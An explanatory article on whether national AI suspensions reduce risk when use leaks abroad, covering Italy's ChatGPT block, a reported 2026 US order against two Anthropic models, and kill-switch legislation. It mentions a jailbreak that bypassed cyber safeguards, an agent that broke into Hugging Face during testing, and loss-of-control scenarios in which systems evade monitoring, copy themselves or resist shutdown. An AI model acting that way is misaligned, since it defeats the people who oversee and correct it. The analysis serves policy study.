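# Does a National AI Suspension Still Reduce Risk if Use Moves to Foreign Providers?

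## What is a national AI suspension, and how does use leak abroad?

A national AI suspension is a government order that forbids people and companies within one country's jurisdiction from using, offering or training a class of AI systems. In the simplest case, a government decides that a chatbot is dangerous and orders the company that runs it to switch it off. The company complies, but within a day some of its customers, who still need help with coding and writing, open accounts with a foreign provider whose model does roughly the same job. Part of the activity that worried the government therefore continues on servers outside its jurisdiction.

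Leakage occurs when a suspension pushes AI activity to foreign providers, or to models it does not reach, instead of stopping it. Whether the country is safer afterwards depends on how many customers switched, what they switched to, and which risks the government feared.

### What a government can halt

"Switching AI off" can mean halting its use, its supply or its training. A halt on use stops residents from working with a system, wherever it comes from. Italy's data protection authority imposed one in April 2023, when it blocked ChatGPT for reasons of privacy rather than safety. A halt on supply stops domestic developers from serving the model to their customers. A halt on training forbids the long computation that produces new models but leaves existing ones running. In an open letter of March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology,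 asked laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree.

How far a suspension order reaches depends on which country gives it. A host country is one where frontier developers (those with the most capable current systems) or their data centres are located, so its order can stop supply to the whole world. A user country mainly uses AI that others build and run, so its order can stop use only within its borders. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled two of its Claude models for every customer after the US government told it to cut off foreign nationals' access to them, according to the National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Italy's block, by contrast, did not affect access outside Italy.

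So the host's advantage lies almost entirely in its control over supply. A host that bans only domestic use achieves about as much as Italy did, since the same data centres keep serving the model to foreigners. A user country that bans training stops very little, because hardly anyone there was doing it. Even a host can restrict only its own developers. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, a reply to the open letter, argues that an American halt on training would have no force internationally and that companies and governments elsewhere would keep building.

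### Four routes of leakage

The most obvious way for use to leak abroad is for residents to use a foreign provider. Italy is the best-studied example, but an unusual one because ChatGPT was already foreign. Italians who got around the block returned to the same system instead of switching to a substitute.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed more than 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France of GitHub, a site where programmers store and publish code. In the first two working days after the block, Italian developers who listed an employer were about half as likely as usual to publish a release, a finished version of a program. Over the next three working days, the gap was no longer statistically detectable. Italian searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a computer appear to be in another country, increased,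 as did use of Tor, a network that hides where its users connect from. Kreitmeir and Raschky interpret this as people losing two days to finding a way around the block and then working as before.

That is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The halving shows up in only one of several measures. Total activity on the site did not change detectably, and developers without a listed employer showed no effect. *Beyond Code* (2025), another study of the Italian ban, puts the immediate fall in productivity at 8.7%. Its evidence on VPNs is also search data, which cover all Italian internet users, not just programmers, and do not show who then used a VPN or what for. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) also finds that the ban's effects faded towards the end of its sample, and uses similar search and Tor data to look for an explanation. Some developers may simply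 have gone back to working as they had a year earlier. The Italian case shows that people looked for a way round the ban within days, but it does not give a leakage rate, the share of the stopped activity that moved elsewhere. *Beyond Code* points out that if many Italians stayed on ChatGPT through a VPN, the measured loss of output is too small, because part of the group counted as cut off never lost access.

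Residents can also run a model themselves. Some developers publish a model's parameters, the numbers that training produced, and anyone with the hardware can download and run these "open-weight" models without the developer. Within 24 hours of the June 2026 order, the Chinese company Zhipu AI announced GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters and no regional restrictions on its use. The newsletter aicentral, in *Investor and Informant*, notes that no government order can withdraw a model released this way. At one byte per parameter, GLM-5.2's weights alone fill about 744 gigabytes of memory, so its operators are companies and cloud hosts with racks of specialised chips, and a determined government could find many of them. Smaller open models fit on a laptop, where an order is almost unenforceable.

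A developer barred from training a model at home could rent a data centre in another country, send a team there and finish the same model some months late. There seems to be no documented case of a frontier developer doing this in response to a halt, so for now the concern rests on reasoning about incentives. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026, might create such an incentive. It would stop the construction of new data centres in the United States until Congress passes a law that protects the public from the dangers of AI. Companies that could not build at home would then have a reason to build overseas, unless the Act also prevented that.

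The last route doesn't require anyone to move. Foreign developers grow because a rival is gone, so they pick up its customers in third countries, raise money more easily and spend it on the next model. Zhipu's shares rose by as much as 48% on the Monday after the order against Anthropic and closed 33% up, according to aicentral. That rise reflects investors' expectations and doesn't show that customers switched. The order gave Zhipu a market opening, but it didn't produce GLM-5.2, since nobody trains a model of that size in a day. The newsletter also describes an effect in the other direction. It says several Chinese laboratories had been training their models on Claude's outputs, and the order cut them off from the newest ones.

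The effect of leakage on the home country depends on where the AI is used. When residents log in to a foreign provider or run open weights, they still use AI for the same work inside the country, but from a different supplier. When a developer emigrates, or a foreign rival takes over customers in third countries, the activity moves out. The home country then has less AI at work in its own institutions, even if the world as a whole has just as much. Totals of displaced use don't show this difference. For example, a thousand accounts moving from an American model to a Chinese one would affect the United States differently if the account holders were in Ohio than if they were in Brazil.

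### What a halt is for

Governments can want a suspension for several reasons, and leakage does not damage them equally.

A suspension may aim to remove a faulty system. The June 2026 order had this aim. According to Anthropic, the government was worried about a method of bypassing the safeguards on one model's cybersecurity abilities. Customers who move to a model without that fault have done what the government wanted, so their move doesn't weaken the suspension.

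A suspension can also aim to reduce dependence on AI. If a hospital or tax office can no longer work without a model, switching to a foreign one leaves it just as dependent, but on a supplier over which domestic courts and regulators have less power. Leakage through foreign providers or open weights directly defeats this purpose, while a developer's move abroad may hardly affect it.

A national suspension has difficulty preventing misuse, such as cyberattacks or help with making weapons, because the people a government most wants to stop are also the most willing to use a VPN or a downloaded model. Many of them were never in the country. Leakage can therefore be low on average but nearly complete among attackers.

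Another risk is loss of control over a misaligned system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. This can happen suddenly, if the system evades monitoring, copies itself or resists shutdown, and the harm may spread beyond the country where the system runs. It can also happen gradually, as institutions hand more decisions to systems that optimise imperfect measures of what people want, such as how many cases are closed rather than how many are decided fairly. The staff who could do the work by hand leave, and eventually switching the systems off would cause more disruption than anyone is willing to accept.

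### Who can order a halt

As of late November 2026, no country appears to have ordered an industry-wide suspension. Orders so far have targeted individual products. Italy blocked one chatbot, and the United States acted against two Anthropic models while the company's others stayed available. The American order was the first known use of export-control powers against a particular frontier model. Rep. Ted Lieu's office complains in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the Department of Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law" because nothing better existed. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed ten days before the action against Anthropic, does not provide a better power. It provides for a voluntary framework in which the government can look at some models for 30 days before release, as Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity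 Oversight* (2026) explains.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has had a specific power to restrict or remove general-purpose AI models, the kind that can do a wide range of tasks and that underlie chatbots. *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act allows it to request that a provider restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it, and the Act lets the Commission fine providers that do not comply. Officials may first open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers adequate commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

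The EU AI Act's rules apply to any provider that places a model on the European market, wherever it is based, according to European Commission guidance. This gives the Commission some power over American and Chinese companies, but only the power of a very large user country. The annotated Act at artificialintelligenceact.eu defines making a model available as supplying it for distribution or use in the Union, so a withdrawal removes the model from the European market but leaves it available elsewhere.

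California is in the opposite position. Although only a state, it is home to some of the world's largest AI companies, and an order there could work like a host country's. On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would let state officials order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to act (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026). Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The order would take effect immediately, while courts reviewed it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the imminent danger passed.

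Another recommendation, which comes closer to a halt on training, would create a power to cap the use of AI systems to design their own successors. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists it beside the shutdown orders. None of this is law. Legislators return on 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly. According to Al Bayan's *California Moves to Wrest the AI Off Switch from Companies*, the state's own report also acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable, which is in effect the open-weights problem.

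The AI Kill Switch Act is a federal bill, although Slaughter and May list it among bills in state legislatures. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November and that Lieu hoped to pass it before the current Congress ends. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that companies would have to keep the ability to shut down their models and use it when the Department of Homeland Security tells them to, or face fines of up to $20 million a day. The government would not be able to shut the models down itself.

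Under the U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), an order issued after a "covered incident" would apply only to the company at issue, not to the whole industry. The company must have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year, and developing the technology must have used more than $100 million worth of computing power. Thresholds this high answer Brookings' 2023 objection that officials would have no easy way even to list the companies subject to a moratorium, because few companies meet them.

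The incidents that count include sabotage of a shutdown instruction, unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. All of them must happen outside structured testing, so the bill might not cover a breach that OpenAI disclosed two days before the sponsors introduced it. An agent built on OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. The department would also have little to act on if control were lost gradually, since that can happen without any single incident. And the bill does not cover a company that downloads open weights and runs them for its own staff, because the company offers nothing to third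 parties.

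## How much leakage would cancel the benefit?

Suppose a government's order stops U units of AI use a year, where a unit is anything one can count, such as a conversation or an hour of an agent's work. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each unit on the suspended system carry one unit of expected harm. The order then removes U units of harm. But a share of the use, the leakage rate L, moves to a substitute. So L × U units of use continue, and each carries h units of harm, where h is the relative hazard: the danger per unit of use of the substitute, divided by that of the suspended system. The total change in harm is therefore

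−U + LUh = −U(1 − Lh).

The halt lowers total harm if L times h is below 1, leaves it unchanged if the product is exactly 1, and raises it if the product is above 1.

Suppose a halt stops 1,000 units of use that would each have caused one unit of harm, and 30% of that use moves to a substitute that is twice as dangerous (L = 0.3, h = 2). The 300 units that move cause 600 units of harm, so total harm falls by 40%. If 60% moves instead, the 600 units cause 1,200 units of harm, 20% more than without the halt. These numbers are only illustrative. The Italian studies don't give a value for L, and estimating h would require comparing actual models.

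The break-even leakage rate is 1/h, where h is how dangerous the substitute is relative to the suspended system. If the substitute is twice as dangerous, the benefit disappears once half the use has moved, and if it is five times as dangerous, a fifth is enough. If the two are equally dangerous, the benefit disappears only when all the use moves, and even then the halt does not increase harm. So anyone who claims that a halt makes things worse by moving existing use has to show that the substitute is more dangerous. The rule leaves out new use. A foreign rival that spends its extra revenue on lower prices may attract people who never used the suspended system, and their use adds to the harm.

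A single average for L can also mislead, because attackers move more readily than other users. Suppose attackers account for 1% of use but 80% of the harm, and that 90% of their use moves abroad, compared with 20% of everyone else's. Then about 21% of all use has moved, but that use accounts for 76% of the harm. If the substitute is 1.4 times as dangerous, using 21% for L gives an Lh of 0.29, which implies that the halt reduces harm by 71%. Using 76% gives an Lh of 1.06, which means the halt increases harm by about 6%.

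The rule suits harms that add up with use, such as faulty code, bad medical advice or fraudulent emails. Twice the use causes twice the harm, and the harm one country prevents counts whatever happens elsewhere. Economists would call preventing such harms a summation public good, because everyone benefits, including those who contributed nothing, and the total is the sum of what each country contributes. Scott Barrett, in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), gives the example of cuts in greenhouse gases, which matter equally wherever they take place. He also describes trade leakage, the same difficulty that a national AI suspension faces. Countries that cut their pollution raise costs for their own industry, so some of the polluting production moves to countries that don't.

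A single AI system could cause a catastrophe if it escaped its developer's control even once. If a halt removes 40% of AI use, the chance of such an escape doesn't fall by 40%, because it depends mostly on what the remaining systems can do and how carefully their developers handle them, and much less on how many people use them. An escape can even happen before a model has any customers, as with the agent that broke into Hugging Face during a test.

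### Counting developers instead of use

Counting developers makes more sense for this kind of event. Suppose that seven developers worldwide could cause a catastrophe, and that each has an independent 2% chance of doing so in any year. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is then 1 − 0.98⁷, or 13.2%. If a government stops the five developers in its own country, two remain, and the chance falls to 1 − 0.98², or 4.0%.

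The halt could make the two foreign developers more dangerous, perhaps because they take over their rivals' customers and engineers and grow too fast to test their models properly. If the risk from each doubles to 4% a year, the total is 7.8%, still well below the 13.2% without the halt. The benefit disappears when the risk from each reaches about 6.8%, or 3.4 times its original level. This is the value of p at which (1 − p)² equals 0.98⁷.

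That is a wide margin, but it exists only because five of the seven developers are at home. With fewer at home it shrinks quickly:

| Developers stopped, out of seven | Yearly chance of catastrophe if the others don't change | Yearly chance per remaining developer at which the halt gains nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.0% | 13.2% |
| 5 | 4.0% | 6.8% |
| 2 | 9.6% | 2.8% |
| 1 | 11.4% | 2.3% |

If a country suspends the one developer it has out of seven, the whole benefit is lost if the other six become about a sixth more dangerous. The model also covers developers that move abroad. If one of five halted companies reopens in another country at its old level of risk, three developers are active and the yearly chance is 5.9%. If all five reopen abroad, the chance returns to 13.2%.

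When the probabilities are small, this model gives nearly the same results as the additive rule. Seven chances of 2% add up to 14%, close to 13.2%, and addition would put the break-even point at 7% per foreign developer instead of 6.8%. The results diverge when the probabilities are large, because addition double-counts cases in which more than one developer would cause a catastrophe. If each developer had a 50% chance of causing one, the total risk would be 99.2% with seven developers and 75% with two, so stopping five of the seven would remove only about a quarter of the risk.

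Yearly risks also accumulate. Over twenty years, a risk of 13.2% a year becomes about 94%, and a risk of 4.0% a year becomes about 55%. A halt that cuts the risk by 70% in its first year therefore cuts it by only about 40% over two decades, assuming the government keeps the halt in place throughout and no new developer appears abroad.

### When the risks are not independent

The most doubtful assumption in this model is that each developer's risk is independent. Frontier developers use similar methods, so they would probably all share a class-wide defect, meaning a fault that follows from how current systems are built. In the extreme case, such a defect is the only source of risk. If there is a 2% chance that the common method leads to catastrophe in anyone's hands, the world's risk is then 2% whether seven developers use it or two. Stopping five of them would reduce the risk only if someone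 used the time to find the defect.

More realistically, developers share a problem but differ in how careful they are. Suppose the problem's difficulty is unknown, and any developer whose precautions fall short of it causes a catastrophe. The risk then depends entirely on the least careful developer, because if its precautions are enough, so are everyone else's. If that developer is at home, a national halt lowers the risk to that of the least careful one still working. If it is abroad, stopping five domestic companies that are more careful does not change the risk.

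These cases differ in how individual contributions combine, which is how the economist Jack Hirshleifer classified public goods in 1983. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian illustrates the distinction with a city wall. The wall's strength may depend on the builders' total effort. If the wall varies in height and the enemy can get in at the lowest point, the city's safety depends on whoever built that stretch, which is the "weakest link" case. If the city has several walls, only the highest matters, which is the "best shot" case.

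Seven developers with independent risks are close to a total-effort case, because each one that stops lowers the risk by a similar amount, wherever it is. Developers who share one problem are a weakest-link case. Varian shows that adding participants makes a total-effort system more reliable. It makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include a participant for whom taking care is very burdensome. Each additional country that learns to build frontier systems could be that participant.

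Climate policy can succeed without small countries such as Monaco and Montenegro, to use an example from a review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*. Barrett's clearest weakest-link case is disease eradication, which fails if even one country doesn't eliminate the disease. But his account of smallpox shows that acting alone can still be worthwhile. All the rich countries had eliminated smallpox at home before the global campaign began, so their residents no longer caught it from one another. They still had to vaccinate, because the virus could arrive from abroad. A national AI suspension might similarly reduce everyday harms at home but leave the country exposed to a catastrophe that starts elsewhere.

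The case for a national halt is even weaker in a race, where catastrophe threatens only when somebody first builds a system with a certain capability, such as the ability to defeat any attempt to shut it down, rather than at a steady yearly rate. Suppose a domestic developer would get there in three years and a foreign one in four, each with a 30% chance of losing control. Halting the domestic developer would delay the 30% risk by a year and move it to another country. If the foreign developer is less careful and its chance is 45%, the halt adds 15 percentage points of risk, whereas the halt helps if the foreign developer is more careful. If a country's developers are behind in the race, stopping them doesn't even delay the risk.

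Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that a halt works only if it covers all countries. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, AI that is much smarter than people at every mental task, until someone knows how to make it safe. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers a strategy in which the United States halts first and uses its lead as time to negotiate a wider halt, but this still relies on other countries joining before that time runs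 out.

The conclusion that a lone halt changes only when and where the first such system arrives rests on two assumptions that may be wrong. The first is that the halt doesn't slow foreign developers. If some of them train their models on the leader's outputs, as several Chinese laboratories reportedly did with Claude, stopping the leader slows them too. The second is that only the first system determines the outcome. If that system is harmless and does nothing to prevent others, the second developer runs its own 30% risk, then the third, and the total risk again grows with the number of developers, so stopping five of them would reduce it a great deal.

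The campaign group PauseAI concedes, in *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, that a national pause might fail because other countries would continue. It calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by carrying on whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped. That explains why a country might not want to halt alone, but it doesn't make a lone halt useless. Barrett's example of the dilemma is pollution in the Great Lakes, where the United States and Canada would each prefer that only the other cleaned up. If only Canada does so, it pays for the cleanup and the lakes are still cleaner than before. PauseAI also worries that an uncooperative country might be the first to build human-level AI, and in a race like that a lone halt can be useless or harmful.

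### "If we do not, someone else will"

People often sum this up as "if we do not build it, someone else will," an argument that both politicians and developers use. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes a race between companies that want to slow down, or say they do, but cannot because the others would overtake them. According to Scher and colleagues, Elon Musk has indicated that he is taking part in the race because he believes it would happen without him.

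Under the break-even rule, "someone else will do it" means that L is 1 and h is at least 1, and its supporters have to establish both. If 90% of the halted use moves to an equally dangerous substitute (L = 0.9, h = 1), the claim is nearly true, but total harm still falls by a tenth. If the suspended systems were causing 1,000 serious incidents a year, the halt would prevent 100 of them.

The same argument has long been used to defend arms sales. Christensen's *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes* cites its use by Philip Hammond, a former British foreign secretary, and, allegedly, by Prince Charles. Christensen calls it the "inconsequence argument", which holds that a sale is permissible because the regime would otherwise buy its weapons elsewhere, so its victims end up no worse off. He replies in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* that such sales often do leave the victims worse off. People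 who use the argument are right to consider what would happen without the sale, but they tend to assume the answer.

The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours once relied heavily on similar reasoning. If a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations had chosen another career, a different surgeon would have performed many of them, so her choice of career saved fewer than 100 lives. Todd (2015), in *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)*, gave this less weight, because when somebody turns down a skilled job, the post often stays empty for lack of a suitable substitute. Training frontier models looks more like skilled work such as surgery than like selling rifles, since few organisations have the chips and staff. Serving an existing open-weight model to former Claude customers takes far fewer of both, so replacement there could be almost complete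 within days.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the argument in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. His main example is a scientist who takes a job in chemical weapons research even though he thinks his country shouldn't do such research. The scientist says, truthfully, that if he refuses, someone else will do it. Glover considers this very hard to rebut for anyone who judges actions by their consequences, and he distinguishes it from the weaker excuse that one's contribution is too small to matter.

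Glover answers the weaker excuse with a story about a hundred bandits who raid a village, each taking one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. When they return a week later, they have moral doubts, so each bandit takes one bean from every bowl instead. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, although the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that where harm is a matter of degree, each act counts for its fraction of the total, even if nobody can perceive that fraction. On this principle, a country with 1% of the world's AI use can't dismiss its own halt as negligible, provided the harms add up. But where the outcome is all-or-nothing, as in an election, Glover accepts that a vote that doesn't change who wins has no effect on the result. A national halt can be like that vote if a single developer abroad is enough to cause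 the catastrophe.

In the scientist's case, Glover argues that "someone else will" doesn't by itself show that taking the job makes things no worse. If the scientist refuses, he may do useful research that his replacement might never have done, and a refusal on principle can influence colleagues. Similarly, a government that halts AI development could use the idle engineers and chips for safety research. Its example might also start what Glover calls a spiral, in which each person's choice influences the next, as in a run on a currency. But he warns that it is rarely possible to predict where a spiral will begin or how fast it will grow. He also allows that such side effects aren't always enough to justify refusing. A scientist with little influence, a large family and no other job prospects might be right to take the job, and a small user country whose halt nobody notices is in a similar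 position.

Glover rejects the reply "What if every country reasoned like this?" A state in a balance of deterrence might disarm because the world would be better if every state did, and be annihilated because it disarmed alone. The effect of a national AI suspension likewise depends on what other countries will actually do. A government may still want no part in building something it considers dangerous, and that can be a reason to halt even where the halt doesn't reduce the risk. Glover takes this attitude seriously, but points out that keeping one's own hands clean may harm other people.

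A government has an advantage over Glover's scientist because it can also stop the most likely replacements. In the seven-developer example, if one of the five developers in the same country stops alone, six rivals remain to take over its work. The other four in that country are the most likely to do so, since they have the same customers and can hire the same engineers. A government can stop all five, and the two foreign developers may not have enough chips and staff to replace them.

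## What did the June 2026 shutdown of two Anthropic models show?

The closest thing to a real trial of a national AI suspension began on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department restricted access to two of Anthropic's models and the company switched them off worldwide. The restrictions lasted 18 days.

Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days earlier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Fable was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme, could use it. Anthropic says Mythos finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Anyone who bypassed Fable's safeguards could therefore, in principle,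 use those same abilities.

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found such a way round, or "jailbreak". Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, without saying what the threat was. The formal letter arrived at 5.21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

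The letter required a licence before Anthropic could supply either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Americans could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

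An order about foreigners led to a halt in supply everywhere in under five hours, which confirms that a host country can cut off supply worldwide. The shutdown is weaker evidence about a halt on domestic use, because the government never ordered one.

The speed also depended on Anthropic's choice to comply. Anthropic objected publicly but obeyed a letter that threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order's legal basis is in doubt. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export under the rules Commerce used, since the user never receives the model's weights or code. Another company, Legion Legaltech, sued over the order on 23 June.

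Mythos came back first. In a second letter, on 26 June, the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to supply it to a list of approved organisations, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. The list had over 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

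### What the government feared

Anthropic says it received no detailed explanation for the order. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the day of the order, says only that the company understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak. According to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead cited in the letter the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* adds a concern specific to Mythos, that China might copy the model if it had access, using distillation, which means training another model on its answers.

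All of these may have played a part, but they call for different remedies. A better filter on Fable addresses a jailbreak but does little about a spy who already has access to Mythos, which has fewer filters. Commerce seems to have been concerned about both, since it allowed Mythos to return for named American organisations after assessing "diversion risks", and allowed Fable to return once Anthropic had a new safeguard.

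If Mythos is better at hacking than any other model, a Chinese agency that loses access to it can't get the same capability from a Chinese model, even if many ordinary customers switch to one. But Anthropic was already blocking foreign adversaries, as Axios points out, so most of the people the order newly excluded were in allied countries or were foreigners living in the United States.

### The fix

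During the shutdown, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations with the main model and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic says it stops the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Attackers can try again, though, so the share who eventually get past the classifier could be higher than 1%. Anthropic responds that the output they would get isn't detailed enough to help them.

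The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic does not say how many more. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Before the order, Anthropic had already set Fable's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, and users had complained about it.

The government's testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic says that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong", though the company had an interest in reporting this. If the report is accurate, it is awkward for the government, because the old safeguards were the ones Fable had on the day of the order. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls,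 told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and named CAISI as the body that does such assessments, according to S&P Global (2026). CAISI may have thought the safeguards strong overall but this gap serious enough to close.

Whether the shutdown was needed to get the problem fixed depends on whether Anthropic had already refused to fix it, which is disputed. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to the White House on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A senior official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to IAPP. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to Anthropic denies any refusal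 and says the company had heard no details of the problem. If Sacks is right, the order led Anthropic to make a fix that it would otherwise have made later or not at all. If the source is right, Anthropic could have trained the same classifier with Fable still running, and the shutdown only removed the model in the meantime.

Either way, the repair dealt with a model-specific defect, a gap in one model's filters. Anthropic says that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks and that it expects people to find more of them in Fable. That weakness is a class-wide defect, and the 18-day shutdown did not fix it. Anthropic argued in its statement that government recalls for every narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

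### Could other models do the same?

Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic repeated the exercise with other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could write the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, older model. Anthropic had said on 12 June that the other models didn't need a jailbreak to find such flaws.

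If so, the behaviour Amazon's researchers demonstrated was available throughout the 18 days from American companies and at least one Chinese company. Under the break-even rule, the relative hazard for this behaviour was about 1, and an attacker could switch with almost no difficulty, so the halt prevented almost none of it.

But Anthropic ran these tests itself, when it wanted its models back on sale and had filed to go public. It does have some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic gave it to her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders ask, and that the government's response went far beyond what the report contained. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including people at Nvidia and Adobe, also signed an open letter on 14 June asking the government to lift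 the restrictions.

Officials and Anthropic disagree about what the jailbreak exposed. Officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked Mythos's full cyber abilities. Another official told Axios that the government didn't regard other models as national security threats because none passed the bar Mythos had set. Anthropic says the technique exposed nothing specific to Mythos.

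How much the shutdown reduced risk depends on who is right. If officials are, no substitute came close to what a jailbroken Fable could do, the relative hazard was well below 1, and removing Fable lowered the risk even if every user moved to another model. Anthropic's tests don't rule this out, because they show that other models could do what the report demonstrated, while officials were worried about what else the same technique might make possible. Amazon could settle much of the argument, but it says it doesn't share the details of its discussions with governments. Anthropic has the better case on the public evidence. It names the models it tested, and the one named outsider who read the report agrees with it, whereas the claim about full Mythos abilities comes from unnamed officials who gave no test results.

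The order also took Mythos away from people who were using it for defence. *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Project Glasswing had given institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, access to look for weaknesses in their own software. The break-even rule counts only the harm that AI use causes. If a halt also stops use that was preventing harm, it has to remove that much more danger to break even.

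### Where the traffic went

The best public data on displaced use come from OpenRouter, a platform through which developers send requests to models from many companies. It measures traffic in tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. *Quantitative Analysis*, a post on the shutdown, collected four weeks of these data and concluded that Anthropic's share was shrinking, "eaten by GLM", Zhipu's family of models. The last two rows of this table are sums from its figures:

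| | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic, trillions of tokens | 24 | 29 | 32 | 32 |
| Anthropic's share | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| GLM's share, as the post gives it | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| Anthropic's traffic, trillions of tokens | 4.6 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Share of five Chinese companies, with GLM | 66.8% | 67.6% | 67.2% | 65.8% |

Anthropic lost market share but little traffic. In the last week of the shutdown it handled about 5.6 trillion tokens, about 6% less than in the week of Fable's launch and 23% more than in the week before the launch. The post's description of this as "shrinking in a growing market" is true only if the comparison starts from launch week, when many developers were trying out the new model.

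GLM also had traffic before the order. The post's daily figures put an older version, GLM-5.1, at about 63 billion tokens a day, just under 2% of all traffic. The weekly shares match the traffic of the new GLM-5.2 alone. With both versions included, GLM's share rose from just under 2% to about 7% in three weeks, which is still a large increase.

If Anthropic had kept its launch-week share as the market grew, it would have handled 6.6 trillion tokens in the last week, a trillion more than it did. GLM gained about 1.9 trillion over the same period, so even if every missing token went to GLM, about half of its growth came from somewhere else. The combined share of the five Chinese companies barely moved, which suggests that GLM took much of its traffic from other Chinese models. MiniMax's share fell 4.3 percentage points after launch week, more than Anthropic's did.

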